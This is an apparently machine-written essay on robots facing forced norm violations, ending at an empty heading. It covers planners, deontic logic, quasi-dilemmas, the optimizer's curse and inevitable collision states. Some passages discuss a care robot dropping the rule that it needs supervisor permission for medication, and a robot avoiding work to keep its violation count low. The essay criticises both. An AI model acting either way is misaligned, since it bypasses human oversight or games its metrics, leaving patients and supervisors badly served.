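# When a robot seems forced to break a rule: finding other options, asking, deferring, waiting and refusing

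## What does it mean that every action open to a robot breaks a rule?

Robots in homes, hospitals and warehouses increasingly choose their own actions, guided by norms that engineers give them. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Norms can clash, and a forced violation occurs when every plan the robot can find breaks at least one of them. Much work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into software, is about which norm the robot should then break. Other work first examines whether the robot has really run out of acceptable options, or whether it could still find one, ask someone, hand over the decision, wait or refuse.

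Scheutz and Malle (2014), in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, describe a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home. The robot has a general duty to minimize the patient's pain, but it must get permission from a remote health-care supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the robot detects that the patient is in excruciating pain and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed. The patient asks for a painkiller instead. The robot calls the supervisor several times but cannot get through. Scheutz and Malle stipulate that the painkiller would be appropriate and free of side effects, and that the robot has this information. The robot can either give the drug and break the permission rule, or withhold it and let the patient suffer needlessly.

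A human carer might well hand over the pills. Scheutz and Malle think this would depend on how severe the pain is, and perhaps on how much empathy the carer feels, whether they are willing to ignore a strict order, and whether they could justify it to the supervisor afterwards. The robot has only its software, so it matters how the software determines that no acceptable action is left.

### How a planner comes to report a conflict

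A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* explains the idea with a robot that delivers coffee and mail. A state records which of four places the robot is in, whether it has coffee, whether a man called Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot has the mail, so there are 64 possible states. The robot has six actions, each with preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and effects, which hold afterwards. To pick up coffee, the robot must be at the coffee shop and not already have coffee. Afterwards it has coffee, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same.

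This list of actions, with their preconditions and effects, is the action model. The planner can combine only the actions on the list, and only as the list describes them. In the coffee example, the robot cannot drop the cup and nobody can steal it, because the model includes neither event. *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025) defends such simple models because they are fairly easy to build and use, but grants that most real environments do not meet all their assumptions.

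A simple action model for the care robot might list three actions. Giving the painkiller relieves the pain, but the robot must have the drug and be at the bedside. Calling the supervisor gets permission, but it requires a working connection. Waiting requires nothing and changes nothing. When the connection is down, the robot cannot call, so it has no way to get permission. Every remaining plan either gives the drug without permission or leaves the patient in pain.

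Norms can enter such a planner as hard constraints. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) have the system look for the policy (an assignment of an action to each state) that does the task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. If no policy satisfies the principle, they call the system unrealizable. When the ethics and the task exclude each other, they advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications of the system, and say the developer could extend its model or adjust its ethical information if that seems safe. They don't say what the robot itself should do when this happens.

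Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, shows how hard constraints can quickly leave a robot with no permitted action. In his example, a robot follows the rule "in situation S, do A", but A is wrong in S. The designer adds a list of impermissible actions and a check against it, so the robot no longer does A. It may now do nothing, which is also wrong in some situations. The designer therefore adds inaction to the list and tells the robot to take the best action that remains. If the list covers every action, including inaction, the rule selects no action, so the robot does nothing, even though inaction is forbidden. The robot could instead fall back on the action with the highest utility, a numerical score for how good an outcome is. Scheutz objects that such a score need not reflect how serious each moral wrong is, and that some rights should hold whatever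 the score.

Some designs never reach the point where every option breaks a rule, because they don't count a failure to act as a breach. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) treats norms as guard rails: the agent starts a plan only if it can first prove that the plan is permissible. An obligation then only makes an act permissible once a plan for it comes up. A care robot built this way could leave the patient in pain without registering a violation.

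A planner can also treat breaking a norm as a penalty to be minimised. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) begins with a planner that maximises the probability of obeying every norm at once. When the robot cannot obey them all, that probability is zero for every policy, so the planner cannot choose between them. The paper therefore lets the robot suspend a norm for a time step, with a penalty set by the norm's weight. In its example, a simulated vacuum cleaner has a weight of 1 on keeping the rooms clean, 200 on avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 on keeping people from injury. Broken glass lies in one room, and at each step there is a probability of 0.125 that the person next door walks in. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, for a penalty of 200, so the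 robot vacuums. In a variant, the robot can also warn the person, which may mean interrupting a phone call, a breach with a weight of 5. Warning the person and then leaving the glass on the floor for good carries a penalty of 103.96, so the robot does that instead. No plan satisfies every norm in either version, but adding the warning to the action model gave the robot a plan with about half the penalty. The method assumes complete knowledge of how actions change the world, which Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge is rare in practice.

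A planner can report how large the clash is as well as whether there is one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning (2025)* describes a case where a man called Hal can save his life by stealing insulin. The planner weighs several moral theories, recommends the theft, and gives it a "non-acceptability" score, where any value above zero means there is a dilemma. When the researchers add a law against stealing, the planner still recommends the theft, but the score rises.

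*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the most exact definition of a situation in which every action open to a robot breaks a rule. It defines a moral problem as a set of values, an action theory (its term for the action model) and a start state. The problem is a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all the values. In the paper's example, a hospital robot carrying blood finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. If the designer ranks politeness above the delivery, the robot asks them to move. If the delivery is urgent and ranks higher, the robot uses the horn, except near the theatre, where the ban on danger still comes first.

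Grandi and colleagues consider a simpler policy that ignores the ranking and gives up as few values as possible. They imagine a robot that must either kill a human or leave a door open. Each choice sacrifices one value, so they are equally good under this policy.

Their definition also shows where a conflict comes from. Some conflicts arise only from the start state, some from the action theory whatever the start state, and some from values that no robot in any world could satisfy together. The care robot's conflict is of the first and mildest kind, since it can easily keep both rules whenever the supervisor answers and agrees. An engineer would repair the phone link, or provide for its failure, before changing the robot's ethical rules.

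Grandi and colleagues prove, however, that detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete, as hard as classical planning in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. A working robot may therefore have to stop its search early. A forced violation, as defined above, shows only that the robot found no clean plan, not that none exists.

### When a conflict is a dilemma

Philosophers have a narrower notion, the moral dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, its core features are that an agent ought to do each of two actions, A and B, can do each, and cannot do both. Scheutz and Malle express this in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where O means "it is obligatory that". For the care robot, A is giving the painkiller and B is withholding it.

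In an obligation dilemma, more than one feasible action is obligatory, while in a prohibition dilemma, every feasible action is forbidden. A planner that only looks for violations gives the same output for both, but the difference matters for what the robot should do next. If a rescuer can save only one of two drowning swimmers, few people think she does wrong by saving either one, so her duty is naturally read as "save one or the other". It is harder to read a prohibition dilemma this way, because each option is something the agent must not do.

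Many philosophers have denied that dilemmas are possible, and one of their short arguments relies on two principles. The first, "ought implies can", is that an agent has a duty to do something only if it is able to do it. The second, agglomeration, is that an agent with a duty to do A and a duty to do B has a duty to do both.

1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. The agent cannot do both A and B.
4. O(A and B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
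5. The agent can do both A and B, from 4 by "ought implies can".

Line 5 contradicts line 3, so anyone who accepts both principles must deny that lines 1 to 3 are ever true together. Those who think dilemmas are real reject one of the principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can", while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration. On Williams's view, the care robot has a duty to give the drug and a duty to withhold it, but no duty to do both, which is impossible. Kasenberg and Scheutz's first planner joins all the norms into one formula and tries to satisfy it, so it has something like agglomeration built in.

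A second argument uses neither principle. Suppose that doing B rules out doing A, and that a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever comes with it. Then a duty to do B is also a duty not to do A. In a dilemma there is also a duty to do A, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, which the principle of deontic consistency excludes. Defenders of dilemmas usually deny that duties extend to consequences in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the stronger of the two arguments, because its principles have a better claim to be true by definition.

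A robot that reasons in a standard logic of norms would conclude from a single conflict between norms that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this failure normative explosion. Designers have to block it, and each way of doing so weakens some principle of the logic that looked obvious.

Scheutz and Malle also suggest that "ought implies can" might resolve the care robot's dilemma. Since the robot cannot obtain permission, it has no duty to do so. They say it can then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission, and record its reasoning for the supervisor. But dropping the ban does not follow, because the robot is able to withhold the medicine. A robot that reasoned this way would drop every safeguard that depends on a human whenever it could not reach one.

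### Conflicts that go away and conflicts that may not

Plato's Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. Two norms conflict, but most philosophers would not count this as a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm plainly overrides repaying a debt and the owner can have the weapon back once he recovers. The care robot's case seems similar if we accept the stipulation that the drug is harmless, since relieving excruciating pain then looks like the weightier norm. But a real robot would have only its own estimate that the drug is harmless, and the permission rule presumably exists to check that estimate.

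Other conflicts come from missing knowledge. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. Some readers think the puzzle would disappear if he knew for certain how much difference he would make as a soldier. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, calls such cases epistemic dilemmas, in which one act is right but the agent may be unable to tell which. An agent may also not know all its options. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) uses the term "moral quasi-dilemma" for cases in which every known action breaks a norm and the agent does not know whether a better one exists.

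A forced violation is only an apparent dilemma if more knowledge, more options or more time would remove it. A genuine dilemma would remain even with full knowledge of the facts and the options, and neither norm would override the other. Many people think the mother in *Sophie's Choice* faces one when a camp guard makes her choose which of her children will die. Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all held that no sound moral theory allows genuine dilemmas, and the dispute is still open. A robot's designer does not need to settle it, because a planner's output looks the same whether the dilemma is apparent or genuine. If it is only apparent, a robot that breaks a norm at once does a wrong it could have avoided.

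Conflicts also differ in who caused them. Sayre-McCord reports that Thomas Aquinas accepted that people can trap themselves through their own earlier wrongdoing, but denied that morality ever traps anyone. The usual example is a person who makes two promises while knowing that they conflict. A robot that accepts two urgent deliveries when it has time for only one is in much the same position. Thomas Hill replies that morality must still provide guidance on how the guilty person can act rightly from now on, so a theory or a planner has to give an answer however the conflict arose. The care robot did not cut its own connection, but whoever wrote the permission rule without saying what to do when nobody answers contributed to the conflict.

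A robot in this position can try several things before it accepts a violation. It can look for a third option, an action it hadn't first considered that breaks no norm or violates norms less than the others do. It can ask a person, perhaps someone other than its supervisor, for a fact or permission and still make the choice itself. It can defer, handing the choice to a person. It can wait, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner does when a puddle that would damage it is drying up on its own. It can refuse all or part of the task or instruction. During any of these, it can keep the least bad action it already has as a fallback in case the search or request fails.

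## Why might the fault lie in the robot's model and not in the world?

The care robot's conflict came partly from its short list of possible actions. The simple action model sketched above lets it give the painkiller, call the supervisor or wait. In Scheutz and Malle's story, the robot has just offered to help the patient find a more comfortable position in bed, which needs no permission and might ease the pain a little. A planner with only the three listed actions would never consider this, and would report a forced violation while there was still something worth trying.

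Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues turn this kind of case into a general argument in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot has a vast number of possible plans and knows only part of its surroundings.
2. Its planner examines only some of those plans, using only the knowledge it has.
3. So a clean option may exist even when the planner finds none.
4. If one does exist, a robot that treats the situation as a dilemma is certain to break a norm it could have kept.
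5. Designers should keep their robots' violations as few and as slight as possible.
6. So a robot that has time should look further before it accepts a violation.

The first three steps combine two different problems, the size of the search and what the model leaves out. The textbook coffee robot has only six actions, yet they make about 60 million sequences of ten steps, even if many of those are impossible to carry out. Its world has just 64 states, though, so a planner can work through all of them and prove that no clean plan exists in the model. If the real robot could also put the cup down, the proof would not cover that. Grandi and colleagues' exact definition of a moral conflict has the same limit, because it depends on the action theory the designer supplies. More computing time helps a planner find plans its model already allows, but it can't add an action missing from the model.

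Step 4 is nearly a tautology, since a robot that chooses only among norm-breaking actions will break a norm. It supports the conclusion only when its "if" clause is true. Step 5 is a mild moral premise, because people who disagree about which norm matters more can usually still agree on an action that breaks neither.

### Problems that come without a list of answers

The advice to look harder for another option is older than machine ethics. *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (Philippa Foot, 1983) replied to Bernard Williams, who used moral conflict to attack moral realism, the view that moral judgements can be true in the way that factual ones are. Foot accepted that, on one understanding of obligation, two irreconcilable obligations can exist together. But she argued that social engagements can clash too, and that this is no reason to doubt that there are facts about them. She also remarked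 that someone facing an apparent conflict should first "rack his brains for a way out" and only then conclude that the conflict is real.

Caroline Whitbeck, a philosopher of engineering ethics, gives a reason why people skip this step. *Ethics as Design* (Whitbeck 1998) takes up Stuart Hampshire's complaint that ethics courses train students to criticise actions and not to resolve problems. A judge weighs options that somebody has already formulated, while the person with the problem must first come up with some. Whitbeck's *Teaching Ethics to Scientists and Engineers* illustrates the difference with two questions. One is whether an engineer should report a safety problem to the media and be fired, or say nothing and keep the job. The other is what an engineer should do on suspecting that cold weather weakens a vehicle's gaskets and makes it unsafe. The first question allows only two answers,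 but the engineer in the second can run a test, find out who else is worried or ask for a delay.

Whitbeck compares moral problems with design problems. A design problem rarely has a single right answer, although some answers are clearly wrong and some are better than others. A good design achieves its purpose, meets the stated specifications and respects background constraints that usually go unstated, such as not violating anyone's rights. She says these constraints "may or may not" turn out to be compatible, but she objects to assuming from the start that they are incompatible, because nobody who assumes this will look for a design that satisfies them all.

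*The Moral Designer* (van Amerongen, 2004), a review of Whitbeck's book, describes her example of a rural intersection with a few fatal accidents and an urban one with many minor accidents, when there is money to improve only one. One option is to put cheaper signs at both. Another is to find out more, because if drunk drivers cause most of the urban accidents, rebuilding that intersection will hardly help. A planner that checks a fixed list of actions against the norms and returns the best one evaluates the options it has, but doesn't look for new ones or gather more facts.

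The philosopher Hicks (2014) makes a similar complaint about work on machines in a blog post, *Virtue Ethics for Robots*. He admits that he knows little of the current work in robot ethics, but his impression is that most of it looks for the correct principles and applies them to options that everyone assumes are known in advance. In one of his examples, an armed robot must engage an enemy squad barricaded in a small building with a dozen children. If the robot attacks, it endangers the children. If it keeps its distance, the squad may escape and do harm later. Hicks first calls this a dilemma in which no action is right, then corrects himself by listing other things the robot could do: rush in and rely on its reaction speed, drive everyone out with smoke, or call for support. If any of these would work, the case was never a genuine dilemma.

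Hicks calls the skill of finding such options tactical creativity, which means using the particular features of a situation on the spot. Designers can exercise strategic creativity by developing new approaches to a general type of situation, but they are not there when the robot reaches the building. He concludes that robots are more likely than people to do unnecessary harm because they cannot improvise. His support for this is weak, since how well a machine can invent actions is an engineering question and he relies on the popular image of robots as rigid.

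Hicks also thinks that regret is the right response to a genuine dilemma, even for someone who did the best thing possible. But Foot (2002), in *Moral Dilemmas Revisited*, argues that feeling guilty after a hard choice does not show that one is guilty. Engineers need similar caution when they read a robot's violation log, because the entry "unavoidable violation" will tend to make them blame the situation, and they may never notice that the action model lacked an option.

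### Moral quasi-dilemmas

Kasenberg and colleagues built on Hicks's post and defined the idea. An agent is in a moral quasi-dilemma when it is aware of several courses of action, possibly including doing nothing, that each violate some of its moral requirements, and it is not immediately aware of one that satisfies them all. The known courses must violate different sets of requirements, as in an ordinary dilemma. "Not aware" means roughly that the agent cannot retrieve the answer at once, though it might still recognise a solution if somebody proposed one.

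Read literally, these conditions also cover an agent that has proved no solution exists, since it is not aware of one either. The paper's introduction excludes this case by adding that the agent cannot be certain there is no solution. With that addition, whether an agent is in a quasi-dilemma depends on what it knows, so one robot may be in a quasi-dilemma while another with the same norms, in the same room, is not.

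The paper's first example puts someone in the cockpit of a train whose brakes have failed. Five railway workers on the track ahead will die if the train hits them. A switch would send the train onto another track, where there is one person. The train will reach the junction in roughly ten seconds. This is the familiar trolley problem, but a cockpit may also have buttons and levers whose effects the driver doesn't know, and one of them might prevent all the deaths.

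In the second example, a military drone identifies a terrorist who will soon kill twelve people in a suicide attack. The drone can kill him first, but if it fires immediately it will also hit four civilians nearby. A system that decides only whether to fire would probably treat this as a dilemma. Kasenberg and colleagues cite the "ethical governor" designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others as an example. They suggest that the drone might instead find another angle of attack or try to draw the terrorist away from the civilians. They say they are not endorsing autonomous weapons.

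Quasi-dilemmas differ in whether they can be solved and in why the agent is uncertain. An agent can settle conclusively whether a solution exists only by finding one or by ruling out every possible plan, which is not feasible in general. It may be uncertain because it has too many plans to search or because it lacks information about the world. The train driver mainly lacks information about the controls. The drone has both problems, because it cannot consider every flight path and does not know what the terrorist is thinking.

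A robot can explore its options by thinking or by acting. The drone can compute flight paths without disturbing anyone, but it may have to try luring the terrorist away to learn whether he will follow. The driver has seconds to explore, while the drone has until the attack begins. In either case, running out of time can be worse than choosing the least bad option it knows, so a robot needs a way to stop searching while it can still carry out its fallback.

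Kasenberg and colleagues therefore recommend thinking for as long as the deadline allows, but they are more cautious about physical exploration, because trying something can make the situation worse or destroy the solution the agent is looking for. Sometimes it may be best to accept the case as a dilemma. But some attempts, such as shouting and waving at the railway workers, are so unlikely to do harm that they may be obligatory.

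The paper contains no working system and no experiment. Kasenberg and colleagues say that existing systems either assumed their dilemmas were genuine or ran in simulated worlds small enough to search conclusively, and they place Kasenberg and Scheutz's own vacuum-cleaner planner in the second group. They concede that working out which plans are morally relevant is an instance of the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a program can tell which facts matter to an action. They ask only that a robot search as well as the state of the art allows. They also call for research on how people would blame a robot that explored for too long, or not at all.

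### What a larger set of actions guarantees

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let A be the set of actions the robot first considers, and let B be a larger set that contains all of A. Let c(a) be the violation cost of action a, which is zero for a clean option and grows with the seriousness of the breach. Then

min c(b) over all b in B ≤ min c(a) over all a in A.

The best action in A is also in B, so the best action in B is at least as good. The vacuum cleaner's best option improved once it could warn the person next door. If the added actions had all been worse than the old ones, the planner would have chosen an old one and lost nothing.

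This holds only if the robot knows the costs and can search for free. Neither is true of most real robots.

First, the robot may misjudge costs. Suppose it has a fallback with a known cost of 10 and finds a new action with a true cost of 12. It can only estimate the new action's cost, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2. About 16% of the time, the estimate will fall below 10 and the robot will choose the worse action. If it finds ten such actions, with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks better than the fallback is 82%, and the average true cost of the robot's choice rises from 10 to about 11.6. The inequality still holds because the lowest true cost in the larger set is still 10, but the robot often fails to choose the action with that cost.

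*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated, so the chooser should expect disappointment. In the simplest case, three options have the same true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's value is then overestimated by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the figure would be about 2.04. The effect shrinks when the options really differ. A 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had understated the disappointment, gives an average of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, with the best option chosen 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

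The statistics post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the optimiser's estimate too hopeful, which does not mean that its decision is bad. If the robot knows all its options equally poorly and has no prior reason to favour any of them, choosing the option with the best estimate is still sensible, and extra options still help on average. The damage in my example of costs 10 and 12 arises because the robot compares a familiar fallback with new options it knows little about. A robot that has just improvised some actions is in the same position.

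Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The robot moves each estimate towards what it would have expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. If it expects improvised actions to cost about 12, give or take 2, an estimate of 9 becomes 10.5 and the robot keeps its fallback. The chance that any of the ten improvised actions replaces the fallback drops from 82% to about 21%. However, it is hard to form a sound expectation for a kind of action that the robot has hardly ever tried.

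This remedy does little for errors that are not random. A model that leaves out good options probably leaves out some harms too. If a planner's model omits what smoke does to children, for example, filling Hicks's building with smoke will look harmless. Whitbeck's background constraints go unstated because people in the profession already know them. They are missing from the robot's model, so the more widely the robot searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that breaks one of them.

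Searching also takes time, and the inequality assumes that every action in A is still available when the search ends. On the train, searching carries almost no risk at first, because the switch works as well in the eighth second as in the first. Once the train passes the junction, it can only stay on course, and five people die instead of one. Let p be the chance that another second of searching saves everyone, and q the chance that it makes the driver miss the switch. The expected number of deaths is then 1 + 4q − p, so the extra second is worthwhile only if p is more than four times q. Since the driver knows only that the junction is "roughly" ten seconds away, q starts to rise well before the tenth second.

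A less obvious assumption is that the old actions carry the same penalty after the set grows. New actions usually come with norms of their own, as when the vacuum cleaner's warning interrupts a phone call. The inequality still holds if the planner counts the new breach. But a new ability can also create a duty. Suppose a hospital robot carrying urgent blood passes a patient who has fallen. It has no arm, so it calls a nurse and drives on, and it has broken no norm. An engineer then fits an arm that can lift people. If the robot was excused only because it could not lift the patient ("ought implies can"), it now has a duty to do so. That duty conflicts with the delivery, so the larger set of actions has created a forced violation.

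Giving the robot an arm does not make the patient worse off, but it raises the count of violations, so a robot scored on that count would do better with fewer abilities. Designers can avoid this by assigning a penalty whenever the patient is left on the floor, whether or not the robot could have helped. The robot will then record violations it could not have prevented.

### Fixed options and unsolvable cases

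Philosophers who use trolley cases limit the options on purpose to isolate what drives a moral judgement, so looking for another lever does not answer their question. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, and think that critics who call these cases unrealistic often misread their purpose. But nobody can stipulate that a robot on a real railway has exactly two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds compromises and reframed options to 307 two-option cases, but does not claim that these solve dilemmas in the strict philosophical sense.

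A philosophical example is easy to confuse with a robot design problem. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that should rescue people who fall into dangerous water and should avoid collisions on a bridge that might push someone in. One person is drowning while another blocks the bridge. The example is meant to show that ethical theories can disagree even when all the relevant facts are clear, so the two norms have to clash. An engineer building the robot would first want to know whether it can ask the person on the bridge to move.

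Van Amerongen raises a more serious objection, that a better solution may be at hand in practice but only by-passes the moral question. Putting cheaper signs at both intersections doesn't settle how to weigh minor accidents against fatal ones, and the question soon returns when somebody has to decide how much of the money to spend at each intersection. A robot has the same problem with any third option that breaks the rules less than the others, because it needs weights to judge what counts as less. It can avoid the comparison only by finding an option that breaks no rules, and it still needs a ranking for when it finds none.

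Even if a robot cannot prove that a case is unsolvable, there may be no option that breaks no rule. The argument shows only that such an option may exist, and these options could still be very rare. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. A forced violation, in which every known action is forbidden, looks more like a prohibition dilemma, so logic alone offers little reassurance. Whether a search is worthwhile therefore depends on how often searches succeed, which neither Hicks nor Kasenberg and colleagues estimate.

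Holbo (2002), in *Moral Dilemmas and the Logic of Obligation*, compares a moral dilemma with checkmate. In chess, a player must always move out of check and must never move into it. A checkmated player cannot obey both rules, yet this does not make the rules of chess illogical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holbo's paper supports a reading on which the principles of deontic logic hold only in ideal worlds. On this reading, they serve as rules of thumb in the real world, where agents in a conflict should look for permissible options even though none may exist.

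A robot may act differently depending on whether its software treats the principle that some permissible action always exists as a fact or as advice to keep looking. If the principle is stored as a fact and every known action is forbidden, the robot must infer either that it has missed an option or that one of its norms does not apply. It may then search past its deadline, or drop a norm, as Scheutz and Malle's care robot does with the ban on giving medicine without permission. If the principle is only advice, the robot can search for a while and then stop, with all its norms still in force. Unlike a chess player in check, who can go through every legal move and be certain that it is mate, a robot can seldom check every option. It therefore usually has to stop at a deadline and carry out its fallback without knowing whether there was a better action.

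## Could the robot have avoided the conflict earlier?

A robot that can't avoid breaking a rule now may have been able to avoid it a few minutes earlier. Suppose a hospital robot is carrying blood to a ward 15 minutes away, where it is due at 10:20. At 10:00 a nurse asks the robot to take a second urgent package in the opposite direction, also a 15-minute trip and also due at 10:20. The robot's planner looks only five minutes ahead, and neither package can be late by 10:05, so the robot accepts. At 10:15 the deadline comes within those five minutes, and the planner finds that every plan breaks a rule. By then this is true, but at 10:00 the robot could have declined the second package, and the nurse could have looked for another carrier.

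More searching at 10:15 would not bring that option back. A robot's planning horizon is how far ahead its planner looks. A short horizon can leave a robot forced to break a rule, even if its action model is complete and it searches every plan within the horizon.

### A duty to keep duties from colliding

In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed a second-order duty, a duty about one's other duties, that covers moments like 10:00. People should act so that, if they ought to do X and ought to do Y, they can do both. In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2011), Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel first apply this duty to promises, saying that nobody should make two promises they cannot both keep. They add that "ought" does not imply "can" here. People can have a duty to work towards a life without moral conflicts even if nobody ever achieves one, so a conflict does not by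 itself show that anyone neglected the duty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcus also counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets and be candid with the court. These duties conflict when the client commits perjury, but they would not conflict in a world where clients never did. As the encyclopedia notes, this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. It does help someone who can still change the circumstances, because they have a conflict-free arrangement to aim for. Grandi and colleagues' worst kind of conflict is between values that no robot in any world could satisfy together, so only a change of values would remove it.

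Van den Hoven and colleagues take the term "moral overload" from the economist Timur Kuran. An agent's moral opportunity set contains the feasible options that meet a minimum threshold for each of the agent's values. If this set is empty, the agent is overloaded. Kuran describes how people cope: they make up for the breach later, argue the conflict away, avoid situations that force the choice, or revise their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues add another response, enlarging the set of feasible options. In their example, a parent feels obliged to attend the new neighbours' house-warming party but has a baby at home and no babysitter. With a baby monitor, the parent can go to the party and still look after the baby.

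Their argument has a logical form. With O again standing for obligation, suppose that doing A is possible only with some technology T.

1. It ought to be the case that, if A is a duty, A is possible.
2. A is possible only with T.
3. So it ought to be the case that, if A is a duty, T is available: O(OA → T).

From this they conclude that anyone with a duty to do A should look for T. But line 3 also holds in a world where A is no longer a duty. A care home could satisfy it by repairing the robot's phone link, or by deleting the rule that the robot needs permission. Van den Hoven and colleagues are aware of this temptation and quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who warned that people who change a moral code to avoid dilemmas always weaken it. A robot could exploit the same gap by never entering the patient's room, so that it never learns of any pain. A designer who gives a robot Marcus's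 duty must therefore also penalise it for avoiding work it should have taken on.

New technology can also create conflicts, as the hospital robot's arm did. Van den Hoven and colleagues mention nuclear power, which cuts greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and prenatal tests, which force parents to make a choice they did not face before.

### States with no way out

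Roboticists say a robot is in an inevitable collision state when every trajectory it could follow ends in a collision. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision. The faster a robot moves, the more such states there are.

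Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, writes the definition as follows, where φ is a sequence of controls that continues forever and φ(s, t) is the state the robot reaches at time t if it starts in s:

s is an inevitable collision state if and only if, for every φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision.

To stay out of these states, a planner has to take into account the robot's own dynamics, the future movement of other objects, and an unlimited stretch of time. For example, a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop before a wall. If a forklift is coming towards it at 2 m/s and will not stop, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it matches the forklift's speed. By Fraichard's formula, (v + v_b)²/2a, where v_b is the forklift's speed, this takes 8 metres. If the forklift is only 6 metres away, the two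 will collide after two seconds even if the robot brakes as hard as it can. A planner that checks only the next second and a half would detect no collision during braking and classify the robot as safe.

Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, all of which had worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. None met all three conditions. The guide robots treated moving people as stationary, while the wheelchair allowed for their movement but ignored collisions more than a fixed time ahead. He conjectured that people had prevented collisions by getting out of the way. If he was right, a good safety record among attentive people is weak evidence of how the same robots would do among people who could not see them coming.

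A planner that avoids inevitable collision states always has at least one collision-free trajectory left, as far as its information about the surroundings goes. In a simple model with finitely many states, the planner can find the bad states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which a collision has occurred.
2. Mark every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.

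The planner then rejects any action that leads to a marked state. Continuous systems use a similar idea. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) computes a value function backwards in time until it stops changing. The robot can stay safe indefinitely from any state where the function is zero or more.

### From collisions to broken norms

The same procedure works when the bad states are not collisions. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines safety as staying inside a chosen set of states, with collision avoidance as one example, and penalises "inevitably-unsafe states". If a designer marks states in which the robot has broken a norm, the same backward steps find what could be called inevitable violation states. In the delivery example, the planner would mark the state in which the robot has accepted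 both packages and reject the second package at 10:00.

Checking for norm violations requires a more detailed description of the state than checking for collisions. Whether a robot has hit a wall depends on their positions, but whether it may give a painkiller depends on whether somebody gave permission earlier. The state therefore has to include a record of permissions, as well as a clock for deadlines. Each such item multiplies the number of states to check. The procedure also inherits any gaps in the action model.

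It is harder to say when a conflict became unavoidable if it depends on what other people do. Suppose the care robot's supervisor goes off duty at ten every evening and nobody takes over. At 21:55 the patient is comfortable, so a planner with a short horizon does nothing. If severe pain starts at midnight, the robot will face a conflict with no supervisor to consult. Whether it is in an inevitable violation state at 22:01 depends on how the definition treats the patient. Fraichard assumes that the robot knows how everything around it will move. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) uses a worst-case definition, in which a state is bad if, whatever the robot does, some possible movement of the obstacle leads to a collision. By that definition, the care robot is in an inevitable violation state from ten o'clock every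 night, even though the patient will sleep through most nights.

The robot could prevent this by calling at 21:55 to ask whether it may give one painkiller if the pain becomes severe during the night. If severe pain occurs on one night in twenty, the supervisor would answer about twenty calls for each conflict prevented. That seems worthwhile to avoid a night of excruciating pain, though it might not be if the supervisor had two hundred patients.

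Planners can usually avoid collisions by falling back on stopping, because a robot standing still in an empty room is safe for as long as the room stays empty. With norms there may be no equally safe state, because a robot that stops also stops relieving pain and delivering blood. It is then too strict to require a guarantee against unavoidable conflicts over an unlimited horizon. If the chance of such a conflict is one in a thousand each day, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 97%, and a planner that required a guarantee would find no acceptable state. It makes more sense for the planner to compare how likely and how serious the violations are over a fixed period.

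### A car, a child and twelve metres

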